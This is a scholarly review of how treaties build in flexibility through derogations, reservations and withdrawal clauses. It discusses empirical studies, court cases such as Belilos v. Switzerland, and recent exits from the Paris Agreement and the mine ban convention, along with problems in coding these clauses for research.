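Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, used a global sample from 1981 to 2008 to test whether governments violated particular rights more, and scored worse on two overall measures of human rights, while they had an ICCPR derogation in force. Rights that no state may suspend, such as freedom from torture, make this a good test because violating them is unlawful even during a derogation, when more restrictions on assembly may be lawful.

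| Regime | Rights a state may suspend | Rights it may never suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | More violations | More violations |
| Anocracies (regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features) | More violations of some | More violations of some |
| Democracies | No statistically significant change | No statistically significant change |

Neumayer concludes that the ICCPR fails to protect these rights where they most need protection. That is a fair description of the result, since autocracies increased their violations of rights that the treaty never lets them suspend. But the treaty may still have had an effect, because the increase might have been larger without it. Derogating may also not have caused the violations, since the crisis behind a notice also gives a government reasons to repress. For democracies, Neumayer finds no significant change, which doesn't show that nothing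 changed, especially when few democracies derogate in any given year.

### The pandemic

Before 2020, researchers mostly had to compare governments that faced quite different crises, but during COVID-19 nearly all governments faced the same one. By early May 2020, half of the parties to the American Convention had suspended guarantees, compared with 21% of parties to the European Convention and 8% of parties to the ICCPR, according to figures that Helfer cites. *Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) reports that more than 100 countries declared emergencies, while fewer than 30 derogated.

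Derogation notices are also hard to count. Comstock found 102 ICCPR derogations by 23 states up to February 2021. Chaudhry and colleagues found 92, also by 23 states, in a count that runs four months longer. The gap probably comes from different treatment of extensions or corrections. Renewals also affect the average length, which Chaudhry and colleagues put at 41 days. A government that filed eighteen thirty-day notices in a row would have suspended rights for about a year and a half, but its average derogation would be recorded as thirty days. Fifteen states extended or renewed their derogations, so the 41-day average probably understates how long rights were suspended.

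The states that derogated were not the ones the earlier study would suggest. Guatemala and Peru filed the most notices, and the Nordic countries filed none. In Comstock's daily data, neither the rule of law nor a country's own cases, deaths or protests had a statistically significant effect. States that had derogated before the pandemic were about twice as likely to do so again. A public statement by the World Health Organization (WHO) raised the chance of a derogation by about 30%, and Comstock concludes that governments took their cue from the WHO. The WHO's statements were the same for every country on a given day, so they can help explain when states derogated but not which states did. The statements may also have coincided with the weeks when governments were imposing lockdowns for other reasons, which could explain the timing of the derogations.

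Chaudhry and colleagues followed the conduct of 139 countries for 69 weeks. States that derogated generally put time limits on their emergency measures and respected the rights that no state may suspend. States that did not derogate were more likely to discriminate, set no time limit and violate those rights. In India, which filed no notice of derogation, police used a ban on gatherings to clear a long sit-in against a new citizenship law.

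This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Neumayer's, because the two studies made different comparisons. Neumayer compared periods with a derogation to periods without one, while the pandemic study compared governments that derogated with others in the same crisis. Violations can rise when a government derogates and still be lower than in a country that suspends rights without notice. The pandemic results don't show that filing a notice restrains governments, because those that intended to behave well may have been more likely to file. Chaudhry and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation, along with the closer monitoring that a notice attracts.

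### The war in Ukraine

Ukraine derogated from the ICCPR and the European Convention in 2015 over the fighting in Donetsk and Luhansk. It widened the derogation after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when it declared martial law nationwide. It has since extended martial law many times, usually for ninety days, and in 2024 it shortened the list of rights it was suspending under the European Convention. By the five-year test Ukraine is a serial derogator, a category that researchers examine for signs of abuse, but hardly anyone doubts that its emergency is real. Studies that use duration to look for abuse therefore need to measure the threat as well.

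Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights until September 2022 and filed no derogation over the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for widespread killings and torture there.

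## Reservations

A reservation keeps a state from taking on some of a treaty's obligations, whereas a derogation suspends obligations the state has already accepted. A state therefore makes its reservations when it signs or joins a treaty. If it makes one at signature and ratifies later, the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires it to confirm the reservation when it ratifies. The state must put the reservation in writing and send it to the other parties and any state entitled to join. It can withdraw the reservation at any time without anyone's consent.

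More detailed rules appear in the Centre for International Law's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), an unofficial copy of guidelines that the International Law Commission adopted that year. For example, a state that has already joined a treaty can add a reservation only if the treaty allows it or no other party opposes it. Without this rule, a government that came to dislike an obligation could reserve against it, and escape clauses would have little purpose.

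### Acceptance and objection

If a treaty expressly authorises a reservation, the other parties normally don't need to accept it. If the treaty founds an international organisation, the organisation's competent body must accept the reservation. If a small group of states made the treaty on the understanding that all of them would apply all of it, every party must accept the reservation. In other cases, Article 20 of the Vienna Convention lets each party accept or object for itself, and a party that doesn't object within twelve months counts as having accepted.

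Suppose ten states join a fisheries treaty, and one enters a reservation to the duty to let foreign inspectors board its boats. Six of the other nine accept the reservation or say nothing, two object, and one objects and adds that the treaty will not apply between it and the reserving state.

| Relationship | Pairs of states | What applies between them |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving state and those that accept or stay silent | 6 | The treaty without the boarding duty, in both directions |
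| Reserving state and ordinary objectors | 2 | The same |
| Reserving state and the objector that rejects treaty relations | 1 | Nothing |
| The other nine states among themselves | 36 | The whole treaty |

An ordinary objection to this reservation only registers disapproval, so states have little reason to object. *Human Rights Treaties, Invalid Reservations, and State Consent* (Goodman 2002) also cites the lawyer Ian Sinclair's explanation that many governments lack the staff to track other states' reservations. A state's failure to object is therefore weak evidence that it approves.

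A state that exempts its boats from boarding through a reservation to the fisheries treaty can't board the other states' boats either. Under a human rights treaty, the reserving state gives up nothing in return for its exemption. If one state reserves against the right to a public trial, the others still owe public trials to the people in their own courts, and the guidelines confirm that their obligations stay the same.

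### When a reservation is invalid

The Vienna Convention lists the reservations that a state may not make but does not specify what happens if a state makes one anyway. Linderfalk (2024), in *Why Severability?*, concludes from the drafting records that the negotiators left this to courts and other decision-makers. Such a reservation could have one of three effects. It could work as the state intended, making the state a party that is not bound by the provision it reserved against. It could invalidate the state's consent to the treaty, so that the state never became a party. Or a court could sever the reservation, leaving the state bound by the whole treaty, including the provision it tried to exclude.

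In 1951 the International Court of Justice advised, without arguing the point, that a state could not be a party to the Genocide Convention if its reservation was incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). On joining the European Convention on Human Rights, Switzerland had declared that the right to a fair trial was only meant to give courts "ultimate control" over the decisions of public authorities. The Court held that this declaration was an invalid reservation, partly because it was unclear which disputes it covered and whether a court would have to review the facts. It then severed the reservation, treating Switzerland as bound by the Convention without it.

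Severance fitted Switzerland's wishes fairly well. According to Linderfalk, the Swiss government told the Court that it meant its ratification to stand even if the Court ruled against its reservation, though it also asked for a chance to reword the text.

Goodman argues that letting an outside institution sever invalid reservations to human rights treaties, so that the state stays bound without them, best respects state consent. The argument depends on whether a reservation was essential, meaning that the state would not have joined without it. Suppose 100 states have each made an invalid reservation, and 80 of them would have joined anyway. Always severing the reservation would be correct for those 80 states, and always voiding the state's consent would be correct for the other 20. A court that examined each case and judged nine in ten correctly would be correct for 90. Goodman accepts that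 a court would sometimes find a reservation essential and treat the state as never having joined.

The result depends on the assumed share of 80, which nobody has measured. In 1994 the Human Rights Committee claimed the power to sever reservations to the ICCPR, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France all protested. The United States argued that a reservation is an integral part of a state's consent. Some governments may also be willing to accept a moral commitment only if a reservation blocks legal claims before an outside body. Trinidad and Tobago had made a reservation to the ICCPR's complaints protocol that excluded complaints from prisoners on death row. The Committee disregarded that reservation in 1999, and the country left the protocol the next year.

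The presumption in the 2011 guidelines lies between the two positions. A state that makes an invalid reservation is bound by the treaty without the reservation, unless the state has expressed a contrary intention or there is other evidence of one. The state may announce at any time that it will not be bound without its reservation. Read literally, this rule could let a state with an invalid reservation leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause.

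Human rights bodies have consistently followed the Belilos approach, but Linderfalk finds that none of them has convincingly explained why. He argues that the purposes of human rights treaties explain it, and that severance would be wrong for many other kinds of treaty. States have slowly begun to use the approach too. Some now object to a reservation by declaring that the treaty binds the reserving state in full, which a United Nations report to the Commission calls an objection with "super-maximum" effect.

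### What the text permits and what states do

Mitchell and colleagues' coding of environmental agreements covers what the texts permit, not what states did. Université Laval gives its full set of categories.

| Wording on reservations | Agreements | Share of all 517 | Share of the 149 with any wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 71.2% | – |
| No reservations allowed | 81 | 15.7% | 54.4% |
| Allowed only at ratification | 24 | 4.6% | 16.1% |
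| All allowed | 23 | 4.4% | 15.4% |
| Some allowed | 21 | 4.1% | 14.1% |

When negotiators of these agreements mentioned reservations, they banned them slightly more than half the time. This makes sense, because the default rule already permits most reservations and a treaty needs a clause mainly to change that.

The categories mix timing with content. "Only at ratification" concerns when a state may make reservations, while "all" and "some" concern what it may reserve against. A treaty that allowed any reservation, but only at ratification, would fit two categories. "Some allowed" could cover both a treaty that permits only a few listed reservations and one that bans reservations to a single article, although the second leaves states much freer. Separate variables for timing and content would avoid both problems.

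Koremenos found reservations in 1% of economic agreements and 32% of human rights agreements, counting only reservations that states had actually made by the time the agreements entered into force. Part of the gap comes from the number of parties. A state that wants to change a bilateral treaty before it enters into force is asking to renegotiate it, and the guidelines do not count such a request as a reservation. Helfer notes that most agreements in an earlier version of the COIL sample were bilateral. If a fifth of the economic agreements and nine tenths of the human rights agreements have more than two parties, the shares with reservations among those agreements rise to 5% and about 36%. Human rights agreements would then have reservations about seven times as often as economic agreements, instead of 32 times.

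The remaining gap is still large, probably in part because a human rights reservation has no reciprocal price.

The number of reservations also depends on the date of the count. The European Convention entered into force in 1953, but Switzerland made its reservations in 1974, so a count at entry into force would miss them. Human rights treaties often gain members for decades, and their later reservations could easily outnumber the early ones.

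A statement is legally a reservation if it is meant to exclude or change a treaty obligation, whatever the state calls it, so coders can't rely on the label. This is especially important where a treaty bans reservations, because a state that wants one anyway has a reason to call it a "declaration". A coder who searches only for the word "reservation" would miss it and wrongly record full compliance with the ban.

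### Grading scope

A simple count of reservations gives an exemption from one court procedure the same weight as a refusal to change any domestic law. Grading each reservation by how much of the treaty it excludes corrects this. A basic scale might give 1 point for excluding a procedure, 2 for limiting one right, 3 for excluding a whole right or group of people, and 4 for making the entire treaty subject to domestic law.

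Another of Switzerland's 1974 reservations belongs at the bottom of this scale. It allowed administrative authorities to hear certain cases in private where cantonal law provided for it, and courts to send judgments to the parties in writing without reading them out in public. Pakistan's statement on joining the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1996 belongs at the top, because it made Pakistan's accession subject to the country's constitution.

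| Question for the coder | Switzerland, 1974 | Pakistan, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Which provision does it name? | The fair-trial article, and only its rules on publicity | None |
| Which domestic law does it protect? | Cantonal rules of procedure | The whole constitution |
| Could a later change in that law widen the exemption? | Yes, but only for publicity | Yes, for any right in the treaty |
| What did the state call it? | Reservation | Declaration |
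| Scope | 1 | 4 |

The guidelines support treating these two as far apart. A state may make a reservation to protect specific rules of domestic law in force at the time, if it leaves the treaty's essential elements intact. The reservation must also be worded clearly enough for others to understand what it excludes. A reader cannot tell from Pakistan's statement which obligations the country accepted, at least without a thorough knowledge of Pakistani constitutional law.

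A court can find a reservation invalid for reasons other than its scope. In *Weber v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court found a narrow Swiss reservation invalid because Switzerland had not attached a brief statement of the laws concerned, as the European Convention requires. The Court did not need to decide whether the reservation was too general. Researchers who used court rulings to measure scope would therefore code this reservation as far broader than it was.

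### Which states reserve, and against what

*Qualified Ratification* (Neumayer 2007) tests two accounts of which countries enter reservations, using six core human rights treaties. On the first account, reservations let countries adapt a treaty to their circumstances, and countries that take human rights seriously use them most, so liberal democracies should have more. On the second, reservations damage the human rights system, so liberal democracies should have fewer, perhaps with some exceptions among them. Neumayer finds that liberal democracies have more reservations, as the first account predicts.

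His count includes understandings and declarations as well as reservations. An understanding or declaration that only explains how a state reads a term leaves that state's obligations unchanged. Democracies with large legal departments and parliaments that examine treaties may produce more such statements. The finding therefore shows that democracies qualify their ratifications more often, but not that they exclude more of the treaty. A few statements as broad as Pakistan's could exclude more than a long list of Swiss ones.

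Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020), in *Reserving Rights*, examine treaty provisions as well as the states that make reservations. They coded reservations to ten core human rights treaties by article and paragraph, and graded how demanding each provision is. A demanding provision creates a strong and precise obligation that requires action at home, such as the duty in the women's convention to repeal discriminatory criminal laws. The duty to take "appropriate measures" to change social customs is much less precise. They find that demanding provisions attract more reservations, and that regime type and legal system do not fully explain the pattern.

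This design can compare provisions within a single country. If a government accepts forty paragraphs and reserves against the two that would force it to rewrite its criminal code, its regime type is the same for all of them and can't explain why it chose those two. The two studies are compatible, because democracies could reserve more often overall while every kind of government concentrates its reservations on the demanding provisions. General reservations are hard to code with this method. Pakistan's general reservation doesn't specify a paragraph, so a coder has to attach it to every paragraph or to none.

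A later version of the dataset, about 6% larger than the first, has 77,821 observations and 1,013 reservations. If each observation is one state's decision on one provision, states made reservations in 1.3% of cases. Even if the most demanding provisions attracted five times the average rate of reservations, states would have accepted them without a reservation more than 90% of the time. But these figures probably understate states' reluctance, because states are less likely to ratify demanding treaties in the first place.

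### Evasion or an expectation of being held to the rest

A government has no need to exclude any of a treaty's terms if it expects nobody to enforce them. The reservations of liberal democracies may therefore show, much as derogation notices do, that these governments expect courts and voters to hold them to whatever they accept.

*Avoiding Obligation* starts from a similar observation but argues, less flatteringly, that governments use reservations to avoid obligations precisely where those obligations would have consequences. It explains this by how much domestic law already protects the right and how likely domestic courts are to enforce the treaty. Together, these two conditions imply the following pattern.

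| | Courts likely to enforce the treaty | Courts unlikely to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law already meets the obligation | Little to avoid | Little to avoid |
| Domestic law falls short | Strong reason to reserve | Little need to reserve |

This version of the evasion argument also predicts more reservations from democracies, since they are more likely to have courts that enforce treaties. Neumayer's result is evidence against the idea that it is mainly repressive governments that make reservations, but it can't show whether democracies reserve out of candour or to protect laws they don't want to change. The finding on demanding provisions doesn't distinguish between these motives either, because honest and evasive governments would both reserve where compliance requires the most change.

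In *'Reserved Ratification'*, McKibben and Western suggest why both motives may be present. They argue that executives often ratify treaties that conflict with their own policies and use reservations to head off the challenges they expect at home. The type of reservation depends on those policies and on the executive's relations with the legislature and the courts. A government that uses reservations this way is avoiding a particular obligation because it expects the treaty to have force.

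The evidence therefore supports the claim that governments enter reservations when they expect obligations to matter, but we can infer much less from it about their good faith. The scope of reservations is a better guide to good faith than their number. A narrow reservation leaves a definite set of obligations that others can hold the state to, but hardly any remain if the reservation puts the whole constitution above the treaty.

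Goodman mentions "phase out" reservations among those a state would probably not have insisted on. Recording the date of each withdrawal would also help distinguish a government that reserves while it reforms a law, and then withdraws the reservation, from one that keeps its reservation for forty years. A single count at entry into force cannot show this difference.

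## Withdrawal clauses

A state that regrets a treaty years after joining usually can't add a reservation, but it can often leave. The withdrawal clause sets the terms for leaving, and the time a party must wait ranges from months to decades, depending on the treaty.

### When a party may leave

The United Nations and other organisations publish handbooks of sample clauses for treaty negotiators. Helfer reviewed these in *Terminating Treaties* and sorted the withdrawal clauses into five types.

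| When a party may leave | Example |
|---|---|
| At any time | The International Monetary Fund's founding treaty |
| At any time after a waiting period | The Paris Agreement on climate change, after three years |
| Only at fixed intervals | Oman's 2008 investment treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, which renews for another 20 years if nobody ends it during a twelve-month window |
| Only on one particular occasion | A treaty that allows exit only in a stated period or after a stated event |
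| Automatically, on ratifying a later treaty | Some labour and shipping conventions that newer versions replace |

An earlier article, *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), lists silence as a sixth type. A treaty without a withdrawal clause falls under the Vienna Convention's default rule, so it belongs in its own category.

Treaties with a waiting period also differ in when it starts. Suppose a treaty entered into force in 2000 with a five-year waiting period, and a state joined in 2010. If the period runs from the treaty's entry into force, the state can leave immediately. If it runs from the state's own ratification, the state must stay until 2015. A coder who records only "five years" would miss this difference.

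### Notice, reasons and what survives an exit

Most clauses require notice, usually of twelve or six months. The departing state must meet all its obligations during that time, and it remains responsible for any breach it committed before it left. It can also revoke its notice, as Gambia and South Africa both did after giving notice that they would leave the International Criminal Court (Helfer, 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*).

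Few clauses require a state to give reasons, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are the main exception. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines requires "a full explanation" of the reasons for leaving. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences required a departing party to name the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it left each party to decide whether such events had occurred, much as under the GATT's security exception. A code sheet therefore needs one variable for whether a state must give reasons and another for whether anyone can reject them.

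Some obligations continue after a state withdraws from a treaty. Many investment treaties have a survival clause, which protects existing investments for a period after the treaty ends. *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2020) reports that this period is ten years in 56% of the treaties that UNCTAD has mapped and fifteen years in 20%.

Under the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty or the parties provide otherwise, so a coder should record any clause that allows partial exit. Helfer describes Caribbean governments that sought a partial exit by leaving a human rights treaty and then trying to rejoin it with a reservation on the death penalty. If this works, a state can use a withdrawal clause to add a late reservation that the rules on reservations would otherwise block.

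### Two clauses coded

The Paris Agreement and the mine ban convention differ on most of these features.

| Feature | Paris Agreement, Article 28 | Mine ban convention, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Three years from the agreement's entry into force for that party | None |
| Notice period | One year | Six months, but exit cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict |
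| Reasons | None required | Full explanation required |
| Continuing obligations | Only the defaults | Restates that duties under other international law continue |
| Partial exit | No provision | No provision |

Whether the Paris Agreement or the mine ban convention is harder to leave depends on how long a state has been a party and whether it is at war. Leaving the Paris Agreement takes a new party at least four years and a long-standing party one year, and war doesn't extend the wait. Leaving the mine ban convention takes six months for new and long-standing parties alike, but a state at war can't leave until the fighting ends. A coder who gives each treaty a single score for ease of exit therefore has to assume one of these situations.

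Article 28 also lets a party avoid the three-year waiting period by leaving the United Nations climate convention of 1992, under which governments negotiated the Paris Agreement. A party that leaves the convention counts as having left the Paris Agreement too. The United States had belonged to the convention for decades when it announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, so it could have left both on a year's notice, but it chose to wait. A coder who looked only at the three-year waiting period would have overestimated how firmly the United States was bound.

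### How common withdrawal clauses are

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found withdrawal clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements. The share is 70% in the later COIL sample of 234 agreements. An older survey cited by Helfer found denunciation or withdrawal clauses in nearly 90% of the treaties registered with the United Nations between 1967 and 1971.

The two lower figures come from the same research programme. If the later sample includes all 142 earlier agreements, about 85% of the 92 added agreements must have withdrawal clauses to bring the total up to 70%. Either the added agreements were quite different from the earlier ones or the coding changed between the two samples. The mix of subjects could easily matter, because Koremenos and Nau found withdrawal clauses in almost all human rights agreements but in fewer than half of the security agreements.

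### Why some treaties delay exit

According to Koremenos and Nau, agreements that face an enforcement problem tend to have longer notice periods, and agreements that face a commitment problem tend to have longer waiting periods. Helfer's 2019 lecture reports the same pattern from Koremenos's 2016 book. A commitment problem arises when a government makes a promise sincerely but will have a reason to break it later. For example, a government may promise fair treatment to attract a foreign factory, then find it profitable to seize the factory once the owner has built it.

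The earlier example of an enforcement problem shows why notice helps. Each state gets 3 a year while all cooperate, a state that cheats gets 5 for one year, and everyone gets 1 a year after cooperation collapses. If a state can leave without notice, it gets 5 in its first year outside because its partners are still keeping their promises, so it gains as much by leaving lawfully as by cheating. If it has to give a year's notice, its partners can stop cooperating on the day it leaves. It then gets 3 during the notice year and 1 a year after that, so it would do better to stay.

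This works only if the notice period is at least as long as the partners need to respond. If they need two years to rebuild their weapons, a year's notice still gives the departing state a year's advantage.

A notice period helps much less with a commitment problem. Suppose a foreign company builds a factory for 100 and earns 15 a year from it, so it needs about seven years to recover its money. The treaty protects the factory from seizure while the host government is bound by it. The table shows how many years of protection the factory is guaranteed if the host withdraws as soon as it can after the factory opens.

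| Terms of the treaty | Factory built when the treaty starts | Factory built nine years later |
|---|---|---|
| One year's notice | 1 year | 1 year |
| Ten-year waiting period, then one year's notice | 11 years | 2 years |
| One year's notice and a ten-year survival clause | 11 years | 11 years |

The waiting period makes the early factory worth building but does little for the later one, while a survival clause protects both. This may be why survival clauses are common in investment treaties, where companies keep making new investments throughout the treaty's life. Waiting periods suit agreements in which the parties bear most of the cost at the start. Koremenos and Nau themselves reason that an early withdrawal reduces the agreement's value to the remaining states.

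The finding on notice periods describes an average, and some of the best-known treaties don't fit it. Arms control is a standard case of an enforcement problem, yet the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required only six months' notice and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty requires only three. Governments may refuse a longer delay when they think their survival could be at stake. If so, the notice period is a compromise between protecting the other parties and letting a state leave quickly when it feels threatened.

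### Investment treaties and the choice of partner

Withdrawal clauses are usually explained as insurance for states against an uncertain future. Huikuri and Shim (2024) point out in *Never Let Me Go* that this doesn't explain why one government accepts different exit terms with different partners on the same subject. To find out why, they coded 2,536 bilateral investment treaties. Of the 2,519 in their breakdown, 3% let a party leave at any time, 49% at any time after an initial term, and 35% only during a limited window, after which the treaty renews automatically.

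They then calculated an "effective commitment period" for each treaty, which is how long a government would be bound if it decided to leave the day after ratifying. It is the sum of the initial term (if there is one), the notice period and the length of the survival clause. A treaty with a ten-year term, one year's notice and a ten-year survival clause has an effective commitment period of 21 years. The periods range from half a year to 51 years.

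This measure treats a treaty with a limited withdrawal window the same as one that a party can leave at any time after the initial term. Suppose two treaties both score 21, but one renews for ten years at a time. A government that decides to leave in year 12 is free of the ordinary treaty in year 23. Under the renewing treaty, it must wait for the window before year 20, and the survival clause then runs to year 30. The measure therefore understates how long renewing treaties can bind a government that decides to leave after the initial term.

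Huikuri and Shim argue that the richer state, whose companies do most of the investing, has more influence over the treaty's text. It wants to bind its partner, but the same terms bind it too. This matters most to democracies, where a new government may want to regulate in ways that foreign investors challenge. Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power, for example, led to a costly dispute. Huikuri and Shim expect a richer democracy to accept a long commitment when its partner is an autocracy that might seize property, and to prefer an easier exit when its partner is also a democracy. They expect richer autocracies to treat both kinds of partner alike.

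The results support this, though the effect is modest. The main regression uses 1,287 treaties, about half the dataset, because data on the other half are incomplete. It implies that when the richer state is fully democratic, changing its partner from the most autocratic to the most democratic shortens the commitment by about 2.7 years, on a scale that runs to 51 years. When the richer state is autocratic, there is no reliable difference. These figures come from a draft. The final version, *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025), makes the same general argument.

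They also find that treaties which leave governments more room to regulate tend to have shorter commitment periods. This counts against Bilder's suggestion that states substitute one flexibility device for another. In investment treaties, strict rules and difficult exits seem to go together, perhaps because a government that distrusts its partner asks for both.

Party politics could also affect exit terms. *Play the Scramble, Avoid the Backlash* (2025) argues that right-wing governments accept investment treaties that are hard to leave because they want to lock in pro-business policies. Left-wing governments sign fewer treaties and avoid such terms. On this account, a government can make exit difficult to bind its domestic opponents as much as its foreign partner. Uncertainty still matters, because a government that expects to stay in office has no need to bind its successors.

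### Founding treaties of organisations

A state that joins an international organisation accepts the existing rules and also a procedure for making new ones. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, argue that states which expect to be outvoted demand a right to leave before they join. In their model, the members form a powerful core and a weak group. After the organisation exists, the core can adopt a policy that gains it $x$ and costs the weak group the same amount. If the weak group's original benefit from membership is $\theta_W$, it ends up with

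$$\pi_W = \theta_W - x.$$

Suppose the original benefit is 4, and a member that leaves without a legal right to loses 3 through sanctions and damage to its reputation. Without an exit clause, the core can raise $x$ to 7 before the weak group would rather leave. The weak group would then have a net benefit of −3, and if it foresees this, it won't join. With an exit clause and no penalty for leaving, the core can raise $x$ only to 4. If every decision requires unanimity, the weak group can block the policy, so it has little use for an exit clause.

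The model therefore predicts more exit clauses in organisations that vote by majority or give some members extra votes. Daßler and colleagues find this pattern among intergovernmental organisations created between 1945 and 2014. They also cite the Eastern European countries that were about to join the European Union. Member states had by then given up most of their vetoes, and these countries successfully demanded a right to leave.

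In this model, the core holds back to prevent an exit, so a withdrawal clause may matter even if no state has ever invoked it. The statistical evidence is less specific than the model, because organisations that require unanimity may differ in other ways, such as being smaller or dealing with subjects on which members seldom want to leave.

*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), by the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, also considers bargaining power. Meyer asks what other states must concede to reach agreement with a rising power, and uses the answer to explain why multilateral agreements are more likely than bilateral ones to be easy to leave.

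### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 (his original article gives 1,547). Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one party. On average, those 191 treaties lost fewer than the eight parties each that dividing 1,546 by 191 would suggest, because the 1,546 withdrawals also include exits from older treaties, dating back to 1900. Helfer's broader conclusion that a few treaties turned out badly for many parties probably still holds.

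Over the same period, states ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times, or about 21 times for every withdrawal. Since 1975, a state has left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. Exits are therefore infrequent but routine, though legal scholars had assumed they were extremely rare. Older treaties have lost parties more often (14% of those from 1945–49), but they have also existed for longer.

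The count includes many exits that involved no dispute. A government that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old one, and the database records this as a withdrawal even though the government has updated its commitment. Governments also leave obsolete treaties. Other exits were protests against a court or a rule, or attempts to gain leverage. The United States left UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, in 1984 and returned in 2003, after the agency had addressed its complaints.

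Helfer's count of withdrawals excludes revoked notices, so it leaves out threats to withdraw, which may be the most effective use of a withdrawal clause. For example, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, got the changes to airline liability that it wanted, and revoked the notice before it took effect. The count also excludes bilateral treaties and treaties without a withdrawal clause.

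Huikuri and Shim report 176 unilateral terminations of investment treaties between 1995 and 2021. India made 75 of them, Ecuador 25 and Indonesia 21, which together is more than two thirds of the total. A study that treated each termination as an independent event would mostly measure the decisions of these three governments.

In a 2019 study, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when other states had already left. Rising nationalism was not the main predictor. Huikuri and Shim report that the study also found democracies more likely to withdraw. This fits Huikuri and Shim's own finding that some democracies negotiate easier exits from the start, although the two studies cover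 different kinds of agreement.

### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Five countries near Russia recently left the mine ban convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Their exits took effect six months later, on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026. Until those dates they could not lawfully produce or acquire the mines. All five cited the threat from Russia, which has never joined the convention.

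The notice period mainly delayed the five governments' own preparations. They were worried about a state outside the treaty, so the notice period did not protect the other parties from a surprise attack, as it is meant to in the enforcement example. The exits came close together, as expected from the finding on other states' departures. But these countries faced the same threat at the same time, so they might have left at about the same time even if none had influenced the others.

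Ukraine was at war, so a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war ended. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead. Several other parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension, and the Vienna Convention's default rule supports them. The withdrawal clause therefore allowed five countries that feared a war to leave, but kept Ukraine bound while it was fighting one. The drafters probably intended this, since a ban on mines matters most during a war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 have a similar rule.

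The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice under the same clause.

| Step | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Waiting period ended | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| Formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit took effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Time from announcement to exit | About 41 months | About 12 months |

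The United States' first exit from the agreement took effect the day after a presidential election that the incumbent lost, and the country rejoined 107 days later. Huikuri and Shim correctly conclude that the exit clause muted the effect of the withdrawal, but the outcome also depended on the election result and on the rejoining process, which takes only thirty days. Coders who want to know how long exits last should also record the rules for rejoining.

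When the United States rejoined, a new three-year waiting period began, but it had expired by the time the next president who wanted to leave took office. The clause therefore delayed the second exit by only a year. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention.

Some treaty obligations can remain in force for decades after a party withdraws. In June 2024 the European Union gave notice that it would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy, including fossil fuels. The Veblen Institute (2024), a French think tank, welcomed this as a major advance for climate policy. The exit took effect a year later, but the treaty's survival clause protects existing investments for another 20 years, until 2045. A dataset that recorded only the exit date would show the European Union as free of the treaty from 2025, although existing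 investors can rely on it for most of the period in which governments plan to phase out fossil fuels.

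## How the clauses are added up, and why the packages differ

To compare whole treaties, researchers often combine their codes for single clauses into one flexibility score. Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock (2021), in *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry*, studied 2,090 environmental agreements signed between 1945 and 2018. Their index gives an agreement one point for each of six features, so its score is

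$$F = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_6,$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the agreement has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. An agreement with all six would score 6, but according to Université Laval the scores run only from 0 to 3, with a mean of 0.878.

### Scoring the Paris Agreement

The table applies the six item labels to the Paris Agreement and to two treaties from earlier sections. The labels fit the mine ban convention just as well, although it isn't an environmental agreement.

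| Feature that earns a point | Paris Agreement | Mine ban convention | Timber agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to the main obligations | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An explicit right to make reservations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notice period of less than 12 months | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum validity period of less than 5 years | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A right to withdraw from part of the agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed duration with the possibility of renewal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
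| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The Paris Agreement scores 1, for its three-year waiting period. It bans reservations, has no end date and does not provide for partial withdrawal. Its notice period is exactly a year, so it just misses the point for notice. The first item is debatable, because the agreement allows developing countries some flexibility in how they report. That seems to me a lighter duty rather than an exception, but a more generous coder would give the agreement 2.

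The fourth item is also ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a treaty with no waiting period counts as having one of less than five years. The mine ban convention and the timber agreement have no waiting period. If that earned a point, the timber agreement would score 4, above the highest score in the data. The coders therefore probably gave the point only where a treaty states a period (or they did not count the timber agreement's relief clause as an exception). If they did require a stated period, a treaty with a three-year wait would earn the point, but one that lets members leave at once would not.

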